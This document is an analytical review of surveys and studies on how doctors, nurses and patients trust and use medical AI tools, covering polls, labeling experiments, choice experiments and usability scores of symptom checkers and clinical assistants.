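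Doctors may also distrust the people behind AI tools more than the tools themselves. *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a survey of 335 US health professionals, mostly senior doctors in the Northeast. Two-thirds had no confidence in the existing oversight of AI, and only 29% trusted technology companies to regulate it. Yet 73% valued LLMs for literature reviews and 57% supported using them in clinical decisions. Yesil describes a sharp line between administrative help and clinical decisions, but a majority still supported clinical use. The respondents came from a mailing list about health innovation, so they were probably keener on technology than most of their colleagues.

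Philips, which makes medical scanners and software, runs a yearly survey called the Future Health Index. According to Medical Daily's *AI Outpaces Trust in Healthcare as Patients and Doctors Struggle* (2026), the 2026 edition found that gaps in trust among doctors and patients were slowing adoption and threatening patient safety. Companies that sell AI have a reason to see low trust as an obstacle, but whether it harms or protects patients depends on how often the tools are right.

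### The surveys of late 2026

By November 2026, more than half of physicians in a new Doximity survey said they used AI daily, up from 37% in Doximity's earlier survey (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). Vaidya also noted that use was spreading from administration to everyday clinical support, such as searching the medical literature.

Yesil (2026), in *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit*, also reports that 81% of the physicians said AI helped them learn new clinical information, three in four had caught errors in its output, and 28% reported clear policies at their workplace. The errors fit the epocrates result, in which users complained more than non-users. They are also mildly reassuring, because doctors who catch errors must be checking at least some of the output, but the survey can't count the errors they missed.

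Primary care seems to have adopted AI fastest. Elation Health, which sells electronic record software to primary care practices, surveyed primary care clinicians in the fall. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) reported that daily use had risen from 45% in mid-2025 to 75%, as clinicians turned to automation inside their record systems to cope with administrative work. Elation has a commercial interest in that finding, and the figure describes administrative automation, which is the easiest kind of AI for clinicians to use without trusting it.

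### Outside the United States

Elsevier, a publisher of medical journals, surveyed 2,206 doctors and nurses in 109 countries for its 2025 *Clinician of the Future* report. According to FOX 13's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds*, 48% had used an AI tool for work, up from 26% a year earlier, but only 16% used one to help make clinical decisions. Use was highest in China, at 71%, compared with 36% in the United States and 34% in the United Kingdom.

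The American figure is well below Doximity's 47% from spring 2025. Elsevier included nurses, while Doximity surveyed physicians who belong to an online network, and the two asked different questions. Such choices can easily produce ten-point differences between surveys, so it is safer to follow one sponsor's numbers over time than to compare sponsors. The gap between China and the United Kingdom is much larger, but Elsevier's survey can't show why.

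Elsevier also asked clinicians what would make them trust AI tools more. The most popular answers were automatic citations (68%), training on high-quality peer-reviewed material (65%) and up-to-date sources (64%). As a journal publisher, Elsevier can supply all three, and it may have chosen the options with that in mind. Even so, among clinicians who used AI at work, 97% used general tools such as ChatGPT and 76% used tools made for medicine, so many used both.

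Doctors' enthusiasm for AI has outpaced their use of it in other countries as well. *Physicians need more support to use AI* reports a survey of 1,049 physicians across 50 countries and territories, conducted between June and September 2024. Most expected AI to make care more efficient and effective, but many had never used it in healthcare, and most had no formal training. The Turkish survey by Cicin and Gürkan is consistent with this, as 71% of its physicians worked at institutions without AI. Doctors without experience of AI were judging it mainly by reputation, whereas by 2026 most American physicians rating it had used it that week.

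### Nurses, specialties and years in practice

There is little evidence on nurses alone. Elsevier's published percentages combine nurses with doctors, and the AMA and Doximity surveyed only physicians. Nurses made up 39% of the practitioners whom Alsalloum and colleagues surveyed in the Emirates, but the team fitted one model to everyone, so the strong link they found between trust and acceptance may not hold for nurses alone. Alsalloum and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 553 nurses in the Emirates, in which the older and more experienced nurses felt more threatened by AI.

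Whether older or younger clinicians worry more about AI depends on what they stand to lose. In another survey, of 1,020 radiographers in Africa, concern about losing jobs was most prominent among the younger ones. Similarly, the AMA found that 35% of physicians with less than ten years in practice were concerned that AI would erode their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty. Younger doctors have more years of work ahead in which they could lose skills such as reading an X-ray unaided. Experienced nurses may instead fear that a new system will devalue what they already know.

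Physicians in the AMA survey worried more about other people's skills than their own. 70% were concerned about today's students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Physicians can't all be less at risk than their colleagues, so they may not reliably notice when their own judgement is slipping.

Younger physicians use AI more, but the differences are modest. In Doximity's survey, 61% of physicians aged 30 and under used it, compared with 55% of those in their fifties. In Doximity's separate report on physicians' pay, 73% of physicians in their thirties used AI daily or weekly, compared with 66% overall (Becker's ASC Review, *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026*, 2026). Use was highest outside surgery.

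Specialties also differed less than one might expect. In Doximity's main survey, 64% of neurologists used AI, the highest share, followed by 61% of gastroenterologists and 60% of internists. The survey left out radiology, where image-reading AI is most familiar, and nearly all of surgery. Accuracy and reliability was the most common concern in all 15 specialties, cited by 71% of physicians overall and 78% of paediatricians. Family doctors adopted AI at an average rate, but 88% of those who used it did so every day. In the AMA survey, primary care physicians were the most worried about their own skills, at 34% compared with about 25% in medical and surgical specialties, possibly because heavy users see more clearly what they are handing over to AI.

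### The reasons doctors give

Surveys rarely record the reasoning behind doctors' opinions. Negash, Gundlack and colleagues (2025) explored that reasoning in *Physicians' attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, using eight focus groups in Germany with 15 general practitioners (GPs) and 24 hospital doctors. Each group watched a video that defined AI and presented three uses: a symptom checker called Ada, a tool that suggests alternative medication plans, and voice documentation. The researchers then asked what would make the doctors accept or reject such tools. The groups met between June 2022 and January 2023, and ChatGPT was released partway through, so the doctors were mostly discussing AI as something still to come.

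Above all, the doctors wanted AI to make their work substantially more effective or efficient, for example through more accurate diagnosis. One hospital doctor reasoned that if the system's output matched what doctors had done so far, or even improved on it, "why not?" That condition is sensible, but a doctor can apply it only if someone has compared the output with the right answers.

They also wanted to adopt AI at their own pace and keep their autonomy. "It must be voluntary", said one GP, adding that it had to bring both a health benefit and a financial one. Later the same GP said that use must be mandatory for everyone, including hospitals, and most participants favoured mandatory use across practices and clinics if data protection was good enough. Perhaps they wanted every practice to have compatible systems while each doctor stayed free to reject the AI's advice. If use is mandatory,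 usage figures will be high whether or not doctors trust the systems.

Scientific evidence raised trust, but the doctors didn't necessarily plan to read the studies themselves. One would have more confidence in a system if the World Health Organization used it and high-ranking scientists had worked on it. A busy person can hardly do better than rely on such organizations and scientists, but this works only if they have tested the tool. Some doctors also asked who paid. They preferred a non-profit developer to a corporation that wanted to maximize profit, and most wanted experts and regulators to supervise what the system did.

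One German hospital doctor argued that there was no point in using AI unless doctors were willing to accept findings they would not have reached alone. Doctors could question such findings and perhaps verify them, but would sometimes have to trust them. Hardly any of the American radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey took that view of the brain-bleed detector, a real tool with a record of false alarms. The German doctor expected to be able to judge whether the AI's findings were plausible in familiar areas, but not in very complex ones, where checking would no longer be possible.

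GPs worried more than hospital doctors about cost and extra work, since a practice may have to buy the system itself. Most participants doubted that AI could do psychotherapy. Stephenson et al. (2026) similarly found that mental health professionals thought AI could be a useful addition to care but not a replacement for it.

The German groups had 39 volunteers, 28 of them men and most of them keen on technology, so their answers can show which reasons doctors have but not how common each one is. The larger surveys give some idea of that. For example, doctors in the German groups wanted evidence, and so did 88% of those in the AMA survey.

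### What clinicians think of patients using AI

In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians thought that patients' use of general chatbots for health was positive or made no difference, but their views varied by task. For questions about medications and side effects, 68% wanted patients to use AI at least sometimes. For interpreting pathology results, 49% wanted patients to use it rarely or never, and 46% said the same about radiology results. Physicians were almost evenly split on patients looking up new symptoms before a visit, with 40% in favour and 35% against.

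Physicians mostly have to guess how many of their patients use AI. Three in ten thought that more than half of their patients used it, but only 8% said that more than half told them about it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, so some of these physicians may be guessing too high, unless their patients use chatbots more than other adults do. Clinicians can also misjudge patients' attitudes. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported that patients were the more comfortable of the two groups.

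The physicians' task preferences are plausible because a misread biopsy can do more harm than a clumsy explanation of a side effect. But nobody showed them how often a chatbot gets either task right.

### Which AI?

Nearly all of these surveys have the same gap. The AMA asked physicians about 17 uses of AI, but when it asked whether they were excited or concerned, it asked about AI in their professional life as a whole. A physician with an excellent AI scribe and a poor diagnostic assistant had to give one answer covering both. In Doximity's survey, 69% of AI users credited AI with better patient care and outcomes, but Doximity didn't check their patients' records. Many of those users may have meant that they had more time to talk to patients, which is an improvement but doesn't show that diagnosis got better.

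Accuracy is the most common worry, but surveys don't show whether doctors worry about it too much or too little. Suppose one doctor uses a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases and another uses one that is wrong in 30%. After a year of daily use, both will have caught errors and both will report concern about accuracy, though the first may be checking more than she needs to and the second may be missing errors every week.

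## What do patients and the public say?

On October 5, 2026, Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, reported that only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. Less than six weeks later, news outlets reported a Gallup poll in which more than half of respondents were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Few people can have changed their minds in that time, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions the two teams asked.

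### A quarter or a half?

*Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Gallup respondents were comfortable only if a clinician could review and override the AI's decisions. Handler and colleagues also reported comfort with providers using AI, but did not specify that clinicians would have the final say.

Taken literally, Gallup's wording gives AI the larger role, since the AI makes the decision and a clinician can override it. A doctor who "uses AI" may only be having it tidy up her notes, so anyone comfortable with Gallup's arrangement ought to be comfortable with that too. But people answer polls in seconds. The word "override" reminds them that a doctor is there, while "using AI" may make them imagine a doctor copying an answer off a screen.

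The answer options matter too. Handler and colleagues offered a neutral answer, and nearly a third of their respondents chose it. If those people had been required to choose a side and had split evenly, about 41% of respondents would have been comfortable. If the promise of an override had persuaded all of them, about 57% would have been comfortable, which is roughly what Gallup found. So both polls could be accurate for the same public. A pollster could test this by giving each question to a random half of one sample.

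Two other surveys fall between them. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked Americans how they would feel if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), and 30% would be comfortable, according to Inland News Today's *Americans are open to AI in healthcare* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about physicians using AI in clinical decisions, and Medical Economics reported that 36% were comfortable.

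| Survey | Situation in the question | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Healthcare providers use AI | about 25% |
| Pew, October 2026 | Your provider relies on AI for your diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| Annenberg | Physicians use AI in clinical decisions | 36% |
| Gallup, November 2026 | AI makes decisions that a clinician can review and override | more than 50% |

The surveys also differ in their samples and dates, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to wording alone. Pew's October survey provides better evidence because the same people could accept AI for a task on its own, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. For translating for a patient, 26% accepted AI on its own and another 52% accepted it with a review. About half or more accepted AI analysing scans or explaining lab results if a person reviewed the work. For insurance claims,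 only 5% would let AI decide alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part.

Some of the discomfort has little to do with accuracy. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents in the same survey thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% thought it would improve it. More accurate software won't reassure a patient who fears losing her doctor's attention.

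Pollsters also disagree on the trend. Vaidya reported that patients were becoming more comfortable with AI's decisions, while HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) described an Ohio State University survey of 1,007 people in January. That survey had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so a change of less than about five points between two surveys of that size could easily be chance.

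### What clinicians think their patients think

Gallup also found that clinicians underestimate how comfortable their patients are with AI-driven decisions. Only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*). Yesil warns that health systems may delay useful tools because they misread their patients.

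That may be so, but the clinicians' guess is close to the 30% and 36% that Pew and Annenberg found when they asked patients without mentioning an override. If the clinicians were picturing AI that a doctor couldn't override, they answered a different question correctly. They also have little evidence of what patients think, since 29% of the physicians in the AMA's survey had never had a patient mention using AI.

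Patients are comfortable with AI because they expect a clinician to catch its mistakes and override it. Yesil also reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks such as checking medications and gathering symptoms, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Most of the clinicians patients rely on have therefore not been formally taught how these tools go wrong.

### Wanting to be told

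Patients can't judge a doctor's use of AI if they don't know about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between June 22 and 28. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% weren't sure. In the AMA's survey earlier that year, 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in practice. Patients would never see many of those uses, such as summarising research, and physicians who use AI don't use it for every patient. Even so, many of the 37% are probably mistaken.

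Pew found that 72% of adults thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI use. The figure varied little with age, from 68% of those under 30 to 76% of those aged 65 and over. People also wanted to hear about fairly humble tasks:

| Task done with AI | Should tell patients |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 81% |
| Analysis of scans | 81% |
| Explanation of lab results | 80% |
| Notes during an appointment | 72% |
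| Prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling | 56% |

Respondents may have found it easy to say yes because they don't have to give up anything to get disclosure. If a clinic told patients about every AI tool it used, including the one that books appointments, they would soon give the notice about the diagnostic tool as little attention as a website's cookie banner.

In Pew's figures, 86% of White adults wanted to hear about AI in diagnosis, compared with 64% of Black adults. The reason for the difference isn't clear from these figures.

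Telling patients that a provider uses AI does not give them a choice about it or tell them how often it is right. More than half of respondents (53%) felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say. Among the 16% who knew of AI in their care, only 22% understood very well how the provider had used it.

### Chatbots at home

Many people choose to ask a chatbot about their health. One in four US adults, more than 66 million people, have used AI for information or advice about physical or mental health, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). West Health, a nonprofit group concerned with ageing and the cost of care, surveyed about 5,600 adults with Gallup. Other estimates are higher. KFF, a health-policy research group, found 32%, according to Digital Health Insights, and Pew found 34%.

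More than half of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Their reasons for using it say as much about American healthcare as about AI:

- 42% wanted help outside normal hours;
- 27% didn't want to pay for an appointment;
- 21% had no time to make one;
- 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider;
- 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

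Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain because she can't afford the emergency room has accepted the tool, but she might still prefer a doctor.

Patients who use AI for health advice don't necessarily trust it. Tim Lash, who heads West Health's policy centre, told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* that respondents split roughly evenly between trusting AI, distrusting it and being unsure. Lash found this encouraging. Doctors also use AI without trusting it, but they can correct a draft note in three minutes. Patients can best check a chatbot's advice by seeing a clinician, but 14% of users said AI's advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen.

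The Inquirer put that group at about 14 million people, but 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Neither number shows how many people came to harm. The 14% includes both someone whom a chatbot correctly reassured about a cold, who saved a copay, and someone whom it wrongly reassured about appendicitis, who may have had surgery later than she should have. The survey comes closer to measuring reliance than most because it asked what people did, but researchers would need medical records to judge whether those decisions were right.

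West Health-Gallup's *Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools* reports how comfortable people in the same survey said they were sharing symptoms, diagnoses, test results and medications with a chatbot. Their answers may not measure trust in the chatbot's advice, because someone who worries about data leaks could answer "very uncomfortable" and still think the advice excellent.

### Choosing between two visits

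MacKenzie (2026), in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, describes a choice experiment that a federally funded team published in *JAMA Network Open*. The team asked 3,000 US adults to imagine going to the doctor with a rash that AI would help diagnose. Respondents compared mock visits in pairs, picked one from each pair and rated their trust in the diagnosis. Each person considered 12 visits, for a total of 36,000 observations.

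The visits varied at random in six ways: how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, whether a national regulator had approved the AI, whether a national medical institution had certified it, whether a local hospital had certified it, and what data its developers had trained it on.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
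| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by a national regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
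| Certification by a national medical institution | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by a local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Performance had the largest effect on both choice and trust. But the top figure, 32.5 points for an AI that beats specialists, is relative to an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Improving an AI from general-practitioner standard to better than a specialist adds 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician at the visit. If the effects simply add up, a visit with a clinician and an AI of general-practitioner standard scores 19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5, while a visit with no clinician and an AI that beats specialists scores 32.5, so people would lean slightly towards the clinician and the weaker AI.

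The trust ratings differed slightly, as an AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust in the diagnosis more than a clinician's presence did. People may want a clinician in the room for reasons besides the diagnosis, such as being able to ask about treatment.

When the description said that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people, respondents trusted the diagnosis slightly less than when it gave no information about the data, but they were no less likely to pick the visit. A developer with biased data would therefore lose little by disclosing this, but would gain 11.9 points by finding better data.

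Nicholson Price, a law professor and one of the study's co-authors, warned in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will always have the training, time or skill to supervise AI for each patient. Areas short of dermatologists could gain most from an AI that reads rashes, but patients there may not have a clinician present.

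As in other choice experiments, the researchers told respondents how good each AI was, which patients almost never know. A patient who uploads a photo of her rash to a chatbot isn't told whether it performs better than a specialist or worse than a general practitioner. Even if the manufacturer published a performance figure, it would come from a particular set of test images, which might include few rashes on skin like hers. Without this information, she has to judge by cues such as a hospital's logo, a doctor's approval, or how sure the answer sounds, and she may rely on them much more than the respondents did.

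### The same advice with different labels

Eight in ten Americans want a doctor to tell them when AI has helped with a diagnosis. Researchers have tested how knowing this affects people's opinion of medical advice by giving them identical text and changing only the stated author.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labelled identical medical advice as coming from a human physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician.

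That result seems to conflict with the polls. In a survey by Boston Consulting Group, which advises health companies, most people preferred a human assisted by AI to a human alone for tasks such as explaining test results, according to Business Today's *Hybrid care gains ground as patients favour AI-backed doctors* (2026). Perhaps people like the combination in general but rate it lower when they read a particular piece of advice. The two teams also asked about different tasks, which may be enough to explain the difference.

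Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how trust in health information depends on who wrote it and who is named as its author. In an online study with 142 people, some read information written by professionals and others read information written by an LLM. Each person saw some of it labelled as a professional's and some as an AI's, without knowing that the labels could be false. People trusted text more when it was labelled as a professional's, whoever had written it. They also trusted the LLM's text more than the professionals' text, whatever the label said. The type of information (general, about symptoms or about treatment) made no significant difference.

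People trust the LLM's text, but they trust it less when it is labeled as the LLM's. A hospital that discloses which advice comes from AI, as most patients want, should therefore expect lower ratings for that advice than a hospital that says nothing. The effect is probably similar for good and bad advice, because the label is the same on both. If people already trust AI advice too much, as another team concluded after having lay people rate accurate and inaccurate answers, the label might bring their trust closer to what the advice deserves. If the advice is better than they think, the label will make them undervalue it even more.

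Sun and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who found that a response from AI can make people feel heard, but that labelling the response as AI-generated weakens this effect.

Sun and colleagues also brought 40 people into a laboratory and recorded their eye movements, heart activity, sweating and skin temperature as they read. A program used these signals to identify whether a reader had reported high or low trust, and was correct 73% of the time. Reported trust therefore seems to correspond, though imperfectly, to measurable differences in how people read and how their bodies respond.

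### Prior use, education and country

About a third of Handler and colleagues' respondents had already used AI for healthcare, and they viewed it much more favorably than the rest. Among users, 36.6% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of non-users, and 55.5% considered chatbots very or extremely useful, compared with 17.9% of non-users. Handler and colleagues point out that people who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it.

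Clinicians showed the opposite pattern in the epocrates poll, where users of AI complained about trust more than non-users. The two surveys asked different questions, but the difference could plausibly be real. A doctor who uses AI every day notices when it invents a drug interaction, whereas a patient who gets a wrong answer about a rash that clears up anyway may remember the chatbot as helpful.

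Education also mattered. Among college graduates, 46.3% favoured physicians using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. Graduates were also about twice as likely as high school graduates to have used AI for healthcare. Political affiliation, insurance and general health made no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces the risk of chance findings.

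Comparisons between countries are harder because surveys count different uses of AI. Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 13,000 consumers in 15 countries and found that nearly 60% used AI for health tasks, a figure that covers more than chatbots. Chatbot use was 33%, almost exactly what KFF and Pew found in the United States.

Academic research on public attitudes to AI leans heavily on a few countries. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies, of which 28.3% covered the United States, 9.6% Germany and 8.4% China. Only 26 were about healthcare. Across the studies, people tended to support AI they saw as helping human experts, for example in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it seemed to replace human judgement. Americans' preference for an override fits that pattern.

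### Older adults

Younger people are more likely to have asked AI about their health recently, according to the West Health-Gallup survey. In a survey by the medical publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, patients aged 55 and over were less comfortable with AI than younger patients. Older people give more specific reasons for this than a general dislike of new technology.

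For *Exploring Older Adults’ Perspectives and Acceptance of AI-Driven Health Technologies*, Wong, Lee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people aged 60 and over at a community centre in Hong Kong. Their average age was 69, and two-thirds had a chronic disease. None had a negative overall impression of AI, and 21 thought it helpful to some extent in managing health. However, about a quarter had never used an AI product, and some confused AI health tools with ordinary technology such as smartphones, so some of the positive views were about technology that wasn't AI.

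They worried about fraud. Older people are frequent targets of scams, and a stranger's software that asks about their health can look like one. Many also feared that someone would misuse their personal data, especially those who had little experience with technology or had read about data breaches. Others had given up on privacy. One said, "There is no privacy in the whole world", and found AI acceptable for that reason, though on a questionnaire his resignation would look the same as trust.

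The participants wanted tools that were easy to use and designed for people like them, and most insisted that nothing could replace human expertise and contact. They were volunteers from one centre who were well enough to attend three hour-long interviews, and the team excluded people who had dementia or were confined to bed. The study therefore missed some of the people who have the most to gain from health advice at home and the most trouble using it.

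## What makes a tool seem easy to use?

The older people Wong and colleagues interviewed in Hong Kong wanted tools that were easy to use, but what counts as easy depends on what the user is trying to do. Doctors mostly want a tool that saves time and works inside the record system they already have open, while patients want to understand the questions and know what to press next.

### Time and workflow

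In nine of the 40 studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed, ease of use strongly affected people's trust in a tool or their willingness to use it. Six studies found that clinicians would not trust a tool enough to use it unless it sped up complex tasks, shortened reading times or reduced their workload. Two found that a tool had to work with the organisation's other systems. In three, patients wanted convenience and quicker appointments.

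One of the reviewed studies concluded that ear, nose and throat doctors valued efficiency more than accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the Doximity survey, in which accuracy was the most common worry in every specialty. Perhaps the doctors assumed that any tool their hospital bought would be accurate enough, and compared tools on other qualities. Speed is also much easier to judge, because a doctor can tell within hours whether a tool has saved her time but may not learn for months that it missed something.

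Mertz and colleagues also describe a study in which clinicians who thought AI reduced their workload were more inclined to trust it. This makes some sense for an AI scribe, because the doctor has to correct its mistakes, so a scribe that saves time is probably fairly accurate. The same reasoning fails for a bleed detector, because a missed bleed takes up none of the radiologist's time.

Tools often waste time because they fit poorly with existing software. If a doctor must retype each patient's age, symptoms and test results from the record into another window, two extra minutes for each of 30 patients add up to an hour a day. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Clinicians’ Intentions and Influencing Factors*, describe a decision support system that a large Shanghai hospital ran for a year. Utilisation reached only 43%, which they attribute to clinicians' distrust and to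 the system's poor integration with their work. Radiologists who tried a prototype spinal X-ray reader asked its developers to connect it to the hospital's image archive and let them upload many images at once.

Poor fit is not always the main complaint, though. Zheng and colleagues asked 48 clinicians what was wrong with their decision support systems. Safety risks and unexplained recommendations came up 28 times, while impersonal interaction and poor fit with a busy working day came up ten times each.

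### What patients and doctors liked about Simtomi

Simtomi is a symptom checker from the Korean company Mediark. A user types a few words in any of 14 languages, and the program matches them to a standard complaint. It then asks fewer than 20 questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and suggests likely conditions and a suitable department or nearby clinic. A companion program for clinics, Simtomi-Care, turns the answers into a summary for the doctor. For example, it shortens pain in the upper right of the belly to "RUQ pain", where RUQ stands for right upper quadrant.

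Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Symptom Assessment and User Experience*, asked lay people and clinicians in South Korea and the United States about it. Several members of the team work for Mediark. The four groups had very different experience of the system:

| Group | Experience of Simtomi | What seemed easy | What seemed useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Korean users | Used it for their own or their family's symptoms | Clean layout, step-by-step questions | Deciding whether to go to hospital; explaining symptoms |
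| 4 Korean physicians | Used it in practice | Questions in the order of a consultation | Summaries in medical terms; wider range of diagnoses |
| 201 US lay people | Watched a three-minute video | Autocomplete, body chart, simple questions | Finding a clinic; explaining symptoms |
| 7 US clinicians | Tried the app with made-up symptoms and watched a demonstration of Simtomi-Care | Plain language, autocomplete, body chart | Many languages; histories ready for the record |

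Lay users liked being guided by Simtomi's questions. One Korean user noted that answering them made her check her symptoms again and think harder about them. Physicians liked the questions because their order resembled the physicians' own reasoning, and one guessed that the app had shortened first consultations by about two minutes. Simtomi also suited both groups because it translated between the everyday words patients needed and the abbreviations doctors needed.

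The clinicians noticed problems that the lay users mostly didn't. Some of the Americans found that autocomplete missed certain words and that some series of questions were too long. A few doubted that patients in rural areas with poor literacy could use the app, or that older people could manage without voice input. The Korean physicians' hospitals wanted to edit the questionnaires to suit their departments, because a specialist needs more detailed questions about fewer diseases than a general practitioner does.

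The 201 Americans rated how easy the app looked, since none of them had used it for the study. A program sorted their written answers on each topic into two or three groups by similarity, and it had to put every answer in one of them. If a few people complained about the app, their complaints could have been placed in a larger, favourable group, so the percentages may not show them.

Many people came to trust the advice because they liked the interface. Of the 201 Americans, 141 were in a group that found the app trustworthy because it had connections to clinics and asked questions as a doctor would. In Korea, one user trusted it more because its founder was a doctor, and others felt reassured when it put their own words into medical language. None of this is good evidence that the advice was accurate. Another Korean user had better evidence, though from only one case, when her doctor told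 her almost the same thing the app had told her late the night before.

Mediark's developers tested the system on 20 typical cases in each specialty. It listed the correct diagnosis first in 62% of them and among the top three in 76%. Lee and colleagues point out that this compares well with other symptom checkers. But the questions were presumably just as clear and doctor-like in the 38% of cases where the first suggestion was wrong.

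### Ticking boxes or chatting

A chatbot ought to be easier to use than a questionnaire, because people can say what is wrong in their own words. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. For 28 weeks in 2025, visitors to its English page could choose a questionnaire with fixed answers or an LLM-based chat. Both used the same program to pick the next question and estimate how urgent the problem was, so the main difference was how people entered their symptoms.

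| | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions | 100,533 | 16,357 |
| Share of sessions completed | 73% | 54% |
| Median time | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Median number of findings collected | 32 | 36 |

The questionnaire was quicker, and more people who started it finished it. People shared slightly more in the chat, especially about stress and mood, but this was partly because the chat, unlike the questionnaire, began by inviting them to mention recent changes in their lives.

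Users chose which version to use, and chat users were more often teenagers or over 45, so part of the gap may come from differences between the users and not the format. Chat users who finished were also more likely to say they would follow the advice on where to seek care (34.3% against 29.2%). But only 31.2% of those who finished the chat and 5.9% of those who finished the questionnaire answered that question, and people who stay for eight minutes and then fill in a survey are probably keener than most. Marecka and her colleagues work for Infermedica, which makes both versions, so they had little reason to favour either.

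Fewer steps are not always better either. Rheumatic?, a European symptom checker for people with painful joints and muscles, asks between 17 and 76 questions and usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. Jakobi, Boy and colleagues (*Rheumatic?*, 2025) tried it on patients in the waiting room of a German clinic. On a scale from 0 (too few questions) to 10 (too many), the average answer was 5.8, close to the middle. One patient called it a pleasant pastime, since she had to wait anyway, but 76 questions would probably annoy a doctor with patients waiting.

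### Usability scores

Several teams have asked users to rate health tools on the System Usability Scale (SUS), on which products average about 68 out of 100. Jakobi and colleagues used it for the symptom checker Rheumatic?, and in *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology*, patients rated the symptom checkers Ada, which covers all of medicine, and Rheport, which covers rheumatic diseases.

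Four of the papers cover tools for clinicians. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about antibiotics by looking up passages in a São Paulo hospital's treatment guide and passing them to the LLM GPT-4 (*Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*). *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for dermatology* covers a skin-disease tool on the Caribbean island of Martinique. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* covers the prototype X-ray reader, and *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* covers a tool that does only paperwork.

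| Tool | People who rated it | SUS score |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatic? (symptom checker) | 105 patients | 78 |
| Ada (symptom checker) | 600 patients | 76.7 |
| Rheport (symptom checker) | the same 600 patients | 79.3 |
| Antibiotic assistant | 20 physicians, with data on 16 | 82 (median) |
| Skin-disease tool | 64 physicians | 87.7 |
| Spinal X-ray reader | 15 radiologists and residents | 81.3 |
| AI scribe | 30 physicians and psychologists | 78.3 |

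Every tool scored above the average, and six of the seven are within about five points of one another. With so few raters, differences of that size mean little. Individual scores for Rheumatic? had a standard deviation of 16. If the 15 people who rated the X-ray reader varied as much, their average could easily be off by 16 ÷ √15 ≈ 4 points and, less often, by 8. The 600 patients allow a precise comparison between Ada and Rheport, but the two differ by only 2.6 points.

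The studies also tested the tools under favorable conditions. The physicians in São Paulo worked on simulated cases, and staff of Munai, the company behind the assistant, helped run the study. The radiologists used the X-ray reader in a simulated workflow. A tool that seems easy to use on ten tidy practice cases may seem harder to use with a real patient during a night shift.

Patients over 52 gave both Ada and Rheport lower scores than younger patients did. Older patients also scored Rheumatic? lower, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). Developers who test a symptom checker mainly on young volunteers will therefore probably overestimate how easy their typical patients will find it.

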